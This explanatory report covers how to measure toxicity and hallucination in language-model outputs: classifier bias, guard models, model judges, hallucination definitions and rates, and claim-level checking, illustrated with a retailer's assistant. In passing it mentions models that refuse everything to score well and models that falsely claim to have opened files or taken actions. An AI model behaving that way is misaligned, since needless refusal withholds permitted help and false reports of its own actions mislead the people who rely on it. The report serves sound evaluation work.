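Some errors affect particular groups of people more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The names of groups that are often targeted appear frequently in abusive text, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found this pattern across five commercial services in 2024, using more than five million queries. They swapped the name of one group for another in otherwise identical sentences, and also estimated how much each word contributed to a score. The services relied heavily on words such as "black". In one test, Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half were clean. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, which quotes or echoes hateful language to oppose it. For a retailer,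 a grader like this could flag polite replies about hijabs, wheelchairs or Pride flags.

Gehman and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors overestimated toxicity in African American English. They attribute this partly to the detectors' reliance on particular words, including swear words, whatever the speaker means by them.

The best evidence on language concerns German. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German text higher scores than text in other languages, across several datasets and topics. Lee, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, reports that in one comparison, tweets in German scored on average 8.5% higher than their English translations. That difference would have led a site to moderate about four times as many tweets and users. Most tweets score well below any usual flagging threshold, so a slight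 upward shift can multiply the few that cross it.

The researchers found that no single word explained the gap, not even "die", a German word for "the". Arabic, Chinese and Japanese text showed no similar rise. Scores can also be too low in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which one abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. A shop that tests its grader only in English learns little about how it scores text in other languages.

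### When annotators disagree

Human labels don't settle these cases, because even careful annotators disagree about toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call toxic, especially in borderline cases. Jigsaw published almost nothing about who its annotators were, so although outsiders could measure the bias against a dialect, they could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

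Suppose ten of the retailer's staff read the reply "As I have already explained, returns close after 30 days", and four call it demeaning. A majority vote records the reply as clean, the same as a reply that nobody objected to. Recording 4 out of 10 distinguishes the two. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that scores from future tools reflect how much people agree, and that developers report systematic differences between groups of annotators instead of averaging them away.

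Researchers often avoid the problem of annotator disagreement by removing contested texts. For two of their four datasets, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues calculated overall error rates only on texts that all annotators had labelled the same way. This makes it clearer what counts as an error, but the services would probably do worse on ordinary traffic, which includes disputed cases.

### One tool as filter and grader

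Developers also used Perspective to filter training data. They scored a large collection of web text with it and removed whatever it flagged before training the model. Google and DeepMind both reported doing this. Evaluators could then use the same tool to grade the finished model.

A toxicity tool may wrongly flag African American English and miss polite contempt. If it is used to filter training text, it removes harmless writing in that dialect and leaves the contempt in, so the resulting model handles the dialect poorly and sometimes produces contempt. If the same tool is then used to grade the model, it misses the contempt again, and the model gets a good score. Only a different grader or a person could reveal either fault.

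RealToxicityPrompts contains a small version of this loop. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents from the non-toxic end of the scale. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, whereas blocking a list of rude words lowered it only to 0.43. Much of the improvement from further training may be real, but the scores can't show how much, because Perspective was used both to choose the documents and to score the results. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop for DExperts, a later method for steering a model away from toxic text. As recently as May 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* compared DExperts with plain GPT-2 by scoring both with Perspective, though it listed dialect bias and weak detection of implicit toxicity among the tool's limitations.

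### Was Perspective worse than its rivals?

Critics could find so many faults partly because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, for which no comparable record exists. They also note that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech detectors on real-world data, although it still performed poorly.

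The 2024 audit allows a limited comparison. Its figures for explicit abuse come from a dataset of long reader comments, and its figures for implicit abuse come from a dataset that focuses on stereotypes and indirect hate.

| Service | Explicit: clean texts flagged | Explicit: abusive texts missed | Implicit: clean texts flagged | Implicit: abusive texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
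| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Perspective wrongly flagged the fewest clean texts in the explicit set. In the implicit set, Perspective and OpenAI's service each missed more than half of the abusive texts. Half of the texts in each set were abusive, a far higher share than any shop will see, so these rates do not predict how many flags in the retailer's log would be correct. Every figure in the table also depends on the flagging threshold.

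### Moderation endpoints

A moderation endpoint is an online service that returns a verdict and a score for each of several categories. Perspective was an early example, and OpenAI's service is the most obvious free replacement. It distinguishes hate from harassment, so a team can see which one a flag refers to. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the scores are calibrated to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. Calibrated scores are more useful than scores that only rank texts, but a retailer would still need to check the calibration on its own replies.

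Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI fixes the list of categories and offers the model under a single name, "latest", so the model may change while the name stays the same. The first objection is valid, but the second is too strong because OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, also lists a model with a fixed date, 26 September 2024. Choosing the dated model should prevent unannounced changes, although OpenAI could withdraw it, as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

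The accuracy of omni-moderation-2024-09-26 varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores of 0.83 for harassment, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. These scores summarise the trade-off between finding violations and raising false flags across all flagging thresholds, and a perfect model would score 1. The tests date from 2024, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may still be biased towards some demographic groups. OpenAI also warns in its guide that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a reply such as "We can't help with threats against a neighbour" might count against the assistant.

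### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a message is safe. It reads a user's prompt, and often the reply, then returns a verdict, usually with the category of harm. Many guard models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and keep a copy, so no company can change or shut down the retailer's grader. But guards with billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) need specialised chips to run quickly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that one verdict can take seconds on an ordinary processor.

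Some guards can apply a policy that the user writes, so the retailer could supply its own definition of an insult, though sources disagree about which guards can do this. The same paper describes Meta's Llama Guard (2023) as reading a list of harms that users can replace. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories, and NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard as having it. *RePolicy* (2026) also groups Llama Guard with models with fixed categories, and describes DynaGuard as built to enforce users' policies.

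Part of the confusion may arise because a model can accept a policy without applying it. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that another model, Qwen3Guard, accepts a policy as part of its input but still classifies text by its original categories. The retailer could paste its policy into such a model, get plausible verdicts and not notice that the policy had no effect.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image guards, offers a simple test for this. It keeps the image the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict flips. The guard gets credit only if it is right under both policies. The retailer can do the same with text. The reply "That was a daft thing to do, but we can fix it" should fail under a policy that bans any remark about a customer's intelligence and pass under one that allows gentle teasing.

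Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a guard model. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 98% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but 51% on ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot. Both scores measure how well it classifies users' messages, so neither indicates how well it would grade replies from the retailer's assistant.

### General models as judges

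A general-purpose model can also serve as the judge. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3. The published prompt tells the model to rate the manner of the tweet's author, not whether the claim is true, to record the most uncivil passage in a tweet, and to give 0 if a tweet is too unclear to assess. Harsh criticism of a policy counts as civil if it contains no insult or contempt.

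The researchers also withheld each politician's name, party and country, used a fixed version of the model, and set its temperature, which controls random variation, to 0. Other researchers can see exactly what the rating means and dispute it, which they could not do with Perspective. They can repeat the measurement only while OpenAI offers that version.

Guards and judges both now take their definition of toxicity from a prompt that anyone on the team can edit. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users track prompt versions no more carefully than companies tracked model versions. They recommend human labels where possible and open-weight models with clear versions, and ask anyone who uses a model judge to publish its prompt and settings. For the retailer, a judge or guard that reads the whole exchange is the better choice, because many insults in customer service depend on what the customer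 has just said.

### Safe-completion rates

Developers of the largest models have also moved from measuring rudeness towards measuring compliance with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, uses the safe completion rate as its main metric for harmful content. This is the share of responses, including any actions the model takes, that do not violate OpenAI's safety policies. A polite explanation of how to hurt someone fails under this metric, even though a rude joke may pass.

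The prompts resemble difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. The company warns that error rates on the set don't represent average traffic. A safe completion rate of 95% on this set would not mean that one in 20 ordinary replies breaks a rule. OpenAI also tests the model without the filters and other safeguards used in the finished product. Because a model could score well by refusing everything, the report includes a separate measure of needless refusals.

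The rate depends on both the policy and the model. OpenAI applies stricter rules for users under 18, so the same reply can be safe for an adult and unsafe for a teenager. It also says that policies, graders and test sets change over time, and that scores in earlier reports are generally not comparable with the newest ones. Pozzobon's advice to rescore old outputs therefore applies here too. OpenAI partly follows it by publishing new scores for some earlier models beside those of the new one. Outsiders can't produce such scores without the prompts and the grader.

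One of OpenAI's tests of resistance to attack uses the same arithmetic as toxicity probability. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts by the attacker. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 25 in a row about 78% of the time.

### A procedure for the retailer's assistant

The retailer needs to know how often its assistant insults or demeans people and whether that rate is changing, which doesn't require a general measure of toxicity.

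1. Write the policy. The team starts from its definition of an insult and adds hate speech, threats and mockery. For each, it writes examples that breach the rule and similar ones that don't, such as a reply that quotes a customer's swearing in order to answer a complaint. The policy gets a version number.

2. Build two sets of questions. The first has 10,000 questions drawn at random from last month's log, with one reply to each. The second has 400 difficult ones: angry messages, attempts to provoke the assistant, questions that mention religion, disability or sexuality, and questions in each dialect and language that customers use. The assistant answers each of these five times.

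3. Choose a grader that can read the policy, the question and the complete reply, in a version that the team can keep or at least name. It should not be the tool that filters the assistant's replies in the live product, or both will miss the same insults. The team changes the policy for a few replies to see whether the verdicts change with it.

4. Have staff review the results. Two people independently label every flagged reply and a random sample of those that passed. They record disagreements, and if they keep disagreeing about the same kind of reply, the team clarifies the policy.

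5. Look for bias. The team takes clean replies and changes only the group they mention, for example from "a cross for a christening" to "a hijab for Eid", then translates a sample into each language the shop supports. The verdicts should stay the same. A native speaker checks the translations first.

6. Report the two sets separately. Suppose staff confirm four insults in the 10,000 ordinary replies, a rate of 0.04%. In the 2,000 difficult replies they confirm 18, spread over 12 questions. The toxic fraction is then 0.9%, and 3% of the difficult questions drew at least one insult. Combining the sets would give 22 insults in 12,000 replies, or 0.18%, a figure that depends mainly on how many difficult questions the team chose to write.

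7. Keep a control set of about 300 replies and their staff labels. The grader scores it again before every comparison between releases. If its verdicts have changed, the team regrades the saved replies from the earlier release before comparing the two. A team that has relied on Perspective and still has access should score the control set with it before 31 December 2026 and save the results with the date and flagging threshold, because it won't be able to link its old scores to the new grader afterwards.

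## Defining a hallucination and choosing what to count

Most people would call it a hallucination if a model promised a refund that the shop does not give, even if the reply was polite and breached no content policy. Researchers disagree about whether the word covers every unsupported claim, every false claim, or only false claims that the model makes with confidence. They also divide the number of errors by different totals, so the same set of answers can have a hallucination rate of 12% or 57%.

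### Support, truth and admitted doubt

Suppose the retailer extended its returns period from 30 to 45 days yesterday but hasn't updated the help page. A customer asks how long they have to return a jacket.

| Reply | Does the help page support it? | Is it true? | What makes it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days." | Yes | No | Falsehood |
| "You have 45 days." | No | Yes | Lack of support |
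| "You have 60 days." | No | No | Either |
| "It may be 60 days, but I'm not sure." | No | No | Either, if the evaluator ignores the hedge |
| "I don't know the deadline." | Makes no claim about it | Makes no claim about it | Nothing |

Evaluators use "faithfulness" or "groundedness" for agreement with a supplied document, and "factuality" for agreement with the world. Early researchers in text generation used "hallucination" for unfaithful text. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that can't be confirmed from the source. If the source page says 30 days, "You have 60 days" is an intrinsic hallucination. "Collection is free" is extrinsic if the page never mentions collection. As chatbots began to answer questions without a document, many researchers extended the word to false claims about the world, and some extended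 it to replies that ignore an instruction or contradict themselves.

The distinction shows a product team where the fault lies. The assistant did its job when it said "30 days", and the error was the fault of whoever edits the help pages. "You have 45 days" is true, but the assistant had no basis for it and may well be wrong next time.

An admission of ignorance is different because it doesn't mislead the customer about the terms. It may still be a fault, since the help page contained a deadline.

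### Confident errors and the re-elicitation test

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only a confident incorrect response should count as a hallucination. Without a warning such as "I'm not sure", someone who reads "60 days" has no reason to check it. They treat a response as confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty, so they exclude hedged guesses as well as refusals to answer.

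They then ask whether the model can answer correctly when someone puts the question differently. Their re-elicitation test has three steps:

1. Ask the question in its original form. If the answer is right, there is nothing to classify.
2. If it is wrong, ask again in other words, with different instructions and with different settings for random variation. No variant may add a hint or a fact.
3. Label the question according to all the answers. It is a semantic illusion if any answer is right. It is expressed uncertainty if no answer is right but at least one admits doubt. It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none admits doubt.

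"Semantic illusion" is a term from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Changing the prompt may correct a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably needs new information. Testing more prompt variants can show that an error classed as a confabulation is a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on how often the model cannot be prompted to recall the answer.

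Kim and colleagues applied the test to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered short factual questions from memory. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Instructing the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on 30 (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the test doesn't need a large number of paraphrases.

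The labels did help predict which errors could be corrected. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and at most 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

Few researchers make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. The team also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so.

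The seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest average hallucination score to expressed uncertainty (0.61), ahead of confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations but only 31% of the cases of expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore score well overall largely by flagging replies that already warn the reader.

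The size of this effect is uncertain because miss rates varied widely between the seven methods, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points. The labels also apply to a question across all its variants, but the detectors were given only the reply to the original wording. If a model answers "60 days" without hedging and then says "I don't know" to one of the variants, the question counts as expressed uncertainty and the first answer is left out of the hallucination count, although the customer who received it had no warning. If the model first says "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the formal definition makes the question a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although nobody was misled.

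A team that likes the strict definition can avoid both problems by labelling the reply the customer received and using the re-elicitation test only to look for the cause of an error.

A retailer should require the right answer on most of the paraphrases, because the test accepts a single right answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion in the study, Gemma answered only about one paraphrase in six correctly, and Llama about one in eight. A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is a name or a date. But "Can I return worn shoes?" has two possible answers, and a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The retailer should also give the model the same help pages each time, because a new wording may lead the search to a better page and so give the model more information.

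### Groundedness as the alternative

The strict definition needs a known right answer for every question, while a groundedness definition needs only a source to compare the reply with and ignores how confident the reply sounds. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, follows the groundedness approach. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring contradictions with the input or with the training data. On that view, a model that learned an outdated population figure can repeat it without hallucinating, because the figure was in its training data.

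This is useful to a model's developer, who would fix an error from a bad source differently from an invented one. It is less useful to anyone else, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and a user who relies on the outdated figure is wrong either way. Jackson and colleagues instead compare models' answers with facts from authoritative publications.

The choice can also depend on the task. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, tests factual recall. The same company's version of a legal benchmark from the firm Harvey instead compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

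The retailer's assistant is closer to the legal case. The team can check the assistant's answers against the help pages, and can correct those pages separately if they are out of date. Groundedness is therefore the better main criterion. Kim and colleagues' distinction is still worth recording, but a hedged error should still count as an error. A customer who reads "It may be 60 days, but I'm not sure" may still wait 50 days and lose the refund.

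### Four rates

Once a team has labelled the errors, it has to decide what to divide them by.

| Rate | Calculation | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | Bad claims ÷ all claims | How far to trust a single statement |
| Per response | Responses with at least one bad claim ÷ all responses | How many replies contain an error |
| Per question | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
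| Per question not answered correctly | Wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions) | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly |

The rates per claim and per response suit long replies, while the other two suit tests where each question has one short answer. A "bad" claim may be false or unsupported, depending on the definition. The team also needs a rule for splitting a reply into claims.

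A low rate per claim can hide a high rate per response. If a response contains 20 claims, each has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

so a third of the responses contain an error. Errors are rarely independent, though. A thousand such responses contain 20,000 claims and about 400 errors. If each error falls in a different response, 40% of the responses are affected. If the errors come in groups of 20, only 2% are. A team can't work out one rate from the other and has to measure both.

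*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, counted both per answer and per package. These recommendations are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. Across three open models, 85% of the answers contained at least one invented package, while 45% of the recommended packages were invented. Both rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that had already produced invented packages in more than half of the attempts.

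Neither rate measures what a model fails to provide. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for installation commands, two of the methods they compared cut both rates to zero. The share of answers with at least one real package also fell from 66% to zero, so the edited model had stopped naming packages. A hallucination rate should therefore be reported with a measure of useful answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 figures are old now, but they show how much the choice of rate can change a claim of progress. In August 2025, OpenAI published results on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled.

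| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The hallucination rate of gpt-5-main was 26% lower than GPT-4o's per claim and 44% lower per response. GPT-4o did slightly worse than o3 per claim but slightly better per response.

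The two rates have different denominators and count different errors. With 7.2 correct claims per response and an error rate of 4.5%, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If the errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one, far above the 4.8% in the table. The gap is partly due to the response rate counting only major errors, and may also be partly due to errors clustering in the same responses. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

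For short questions, abstentions matter more than the number of claims. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 33% wrongly instead of abstaining (26 ÷ 78), and o4-mini 99% (75 ÷ 76).

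### How AA-Omniscience counts

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative publications. The model being tested gets no documents or tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A model judge sorts each answer into one of four groups. For a question on the energy content of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

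With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, Jackson and colleagues define three metrics:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The denominator of the hallucination rate includes only questions the model did not answer correctly.

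In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, 79 − 67 = 12%. Since 21% of its answers were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

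LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 8%. This does not show that its answers are more reliable. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented small model that knows little and usually abstains.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 8 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 9 | 87 |
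| Net score | 67 | −3 |
| Wrong answers per question | 12% | 8% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong share of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 62% |

The small model's hallucination rate is low because its 87 other responses enlarge the denominator, but when it commits to an answer, it is wrong more often than right. The last row of the table is the relevant one for someone who has already received an answer.

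The rate can even get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2's nine remaining answers were all abstentions, and a new version answers those nine questions correctly. It still gives the same 12 wrong answers, but they now make up the whole denominator, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 100%.

Strong and weak models can both have low rates. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in December, at 4%. On the benchmark's earlier question set, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The metric is a reasonable measure of how readily a model answers wrongly instead of holding back, as Jackson and colleagues intended, but a poor estimate of how much of the model's output is wrong, which is what "hallucination rate" suggests to most readers.

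The net score also has a weakness, because a model that never answers scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first release. That high rank partly reflects how weak the models were, since only three scored above zero and the best reached 4.8.

### Two rates for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra has two published hallucination rates that differ by a factor of 12. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% on AA-Omniscience at the highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark".

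The two tests probably measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI's figure appears among its alignment results, where the company says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also about three, so the benchmark most likely counts false claims about what the model can do, such as claiming to have opened a file when it has no file access. AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers to difficult factual questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

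OpenAI has published too little to confirm this reading. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. OpenAI also changed the figure to 2% and later changed it back.

For another measure in the system card, OpenAI takes conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model, has the new model reply, and records whether the reply contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. As with OpenAI's safe completion rates, the test cases are deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often the model makes errors in everyday use.

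The retailer couldn't use any of these figures to judge how faithfully Astra follows a help page. It also couldn't use them to rank Astra against Fable 5.2. In October 2026, after publishing Astra's 51%, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks reward guessing and so encourage hallucination. They propose a scoring rule under which answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above a chosen level t.

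The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × w

At the chosen level of confidence, answering and abstaining should be worth the same. Setting p = t and the expected score to 0 gives

w = t ÷ (1 − t)

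The model should answer when its confidence is above t, because the expected score is then positive, and abstain when its confidence is below t. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

| Answer only above this confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2's score per 100 questions |
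|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 79 |
| 50% | 1 | 67 |
| 75% | 3 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | −29 |

At a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, the December leader would score below a model that never answers. Its score in an actual test with this penalty could differ, because it might abstain more often if told about the penalty. A fair test states the penalty in the prompt, since "answer only if you are confident" doesn't specify how confident the model has to be.

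Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini gives two more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but also 49 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, o4-mini falls behind once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04 points.

A company can derive the penalty from its own costs. Suppose a correct reply from the retailer's assistant saves $3 compared with passing the question to staff, and a wrong reply costs $27 more than doing so. The loss is 9 times the saving, so the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A mistake about gift wrapping costs less than one about refunds, so the retailer might set different penalties for different topics. The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of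 the time, it will keep answering and losing points.

### What the retailer counts

The retailer defines a hallucination as a statement about a price, deadline or condition that the fetched help pages do not support. It separately counts false claims that an action was taken, because a help page can't show whether an order was cancelled. Its main metric is the rate per response, which most closely tracks the number of customers affected. A rate per claim would reward padding, just as dividing error penalties by length does.

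The team also records whether the fetched pages contained the answer, because that determines whether an abstention is a fault. In this example, the team checks 1,000 replies.

| Reply | Pages contain the answer | Pages do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | 846 | 0 |
| Unsupported answer, stated as fact | 27 | 23 |
| Unsupported answer, with a hedge | 9 | 7 |
| Abstention | 18 | 70 |
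| Total | 900 | 100 |

Fifty replies (5%) state an unsupported claim as fact, and another 1.6% make one with a hedge. The assistant also abstains on 2% of the questions it could have answered. Nearly half of the unhedged errors come from the 10% of questions that the pages don't answer. If the assistant passed all 100 of those questions to staff, the rate of unhedged errors would fall to 2.7%, and the abstention rate would rise from 8.8% to 11.8%.

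## Checking answers for hallucinated claims

To count unsupported claims, someone has to check each reply against evidence. The difficulty depends on what evidence is available. For a question with one short answer, the checker needs only a reference answer, and for a summary, the source document. For a long reply written without a source document, the checker may have to search the web for every claim.

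### Short answers

For a question with one agreed answer, the team writes a reference answer in advance and the grader compares the reply with it. A code check suits only answers with a fixed form, such as a postcode. A search for "30 days", for example, would wrongly pass the reply "The limit is no longer 30 days but 14". A model judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply should avoid most such mistakes.

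SimpleQA works this way, and it requires that "reference answers should not change over time". The retailer's answers do change, so it has to store each reference answer with the version of the help page it came from, and rewrite the answer when the page changes.

Tests of short answers have become too easy for models that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5-thinking, a model from 2025, scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, so even a perfect model would score about 97%.

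A reference answer also covers only the question the customer asked. If the assistant correctly gives the deadline as 30 days and adds that collection is free, the grader finds the expected answer and passes the reply, even if collection is not free.

### Checking against a source document

In a document-grounding test, the model summarizes a text or answers a question based on it, and a grader checks everything in the reply against that text. Nobody has to write reference answers, and the grader can check claims that the test's designers didn't expect.

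Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a well-known hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise the same set of documents, and a trained classifier named HHEM estimates how many of the summaries contain hallucinations. The documents eventually proved too easy and the classifier too weak. Vectara found that models were clustering at the top, which made them hard to tell apart, so it replaced the documents with a harder set.

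Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that draws on a pool of hallucinations labelled by people. FaithJudge grades summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. The retailer could do something similar by putting 20 labelled replies in its judge's prompt, including some with small errors about deadlines. It would need to test the judge on other replies, because the prompt already contains the labels for these.

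Google's FACTS Grounding adds a check for usefulness. Its judge models disqualify any reply that doesn't answer the request, then check the remaining replies for unsupported claims. Without the first step, a model could get a perfect score by copying one sentence from the source document.

FACTS Grounding is now part of a wider suite of factuality tests made by Google, whose model took first place. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends scepticism for that reason, but credits Google with documenting the method, keeping some questions private and accepting other companies' models. Private questions make it harder for other developers to train on the test, but Google also has to keep those questions from the people who train its own models.

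These tests give the model the right document, but the retailer's search software may not find it. If an individual shopper asks about returns and the software fetches the page for business customers, a reply that follows that page exactly is grounded but wrong for the shopper.

### Splitting a reply into claims

A single judgment of a long answer doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The 2023 method FActScore therefore split model-written biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Extracting claims and verifying each one has since become the standard way to check long answers.

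Suppose a customer tells the retailer's assistant that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The software fetches this passage from the help pages: "Return faulty items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, including the delivery charge. We will email you a prepaid label. Refunds reach your account five working days after we receive the item."

The assistant replies: "I'm sorry about the lid. You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, and we'll refund the delivery charge too. Use the prepaid label we email you, or take it to any of our shops. Your money will arrive five working days after you post it."

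| Claim in the reply | Help page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery | Same deadline | Supported |
| The customer gets a full refund | Full refund for faulty items | Supported |
| The shop refunds the delivery charge | Included for faulty items | Supported |
| The shop emails a prepaid label | Same | Supported |
| The customer can take the kettle to any of the retailer's shops | No mention of shops | Not found |
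| The refund arrives five working days after the customer posts the kettle | Five working days after the shop receives it | Contradicted |

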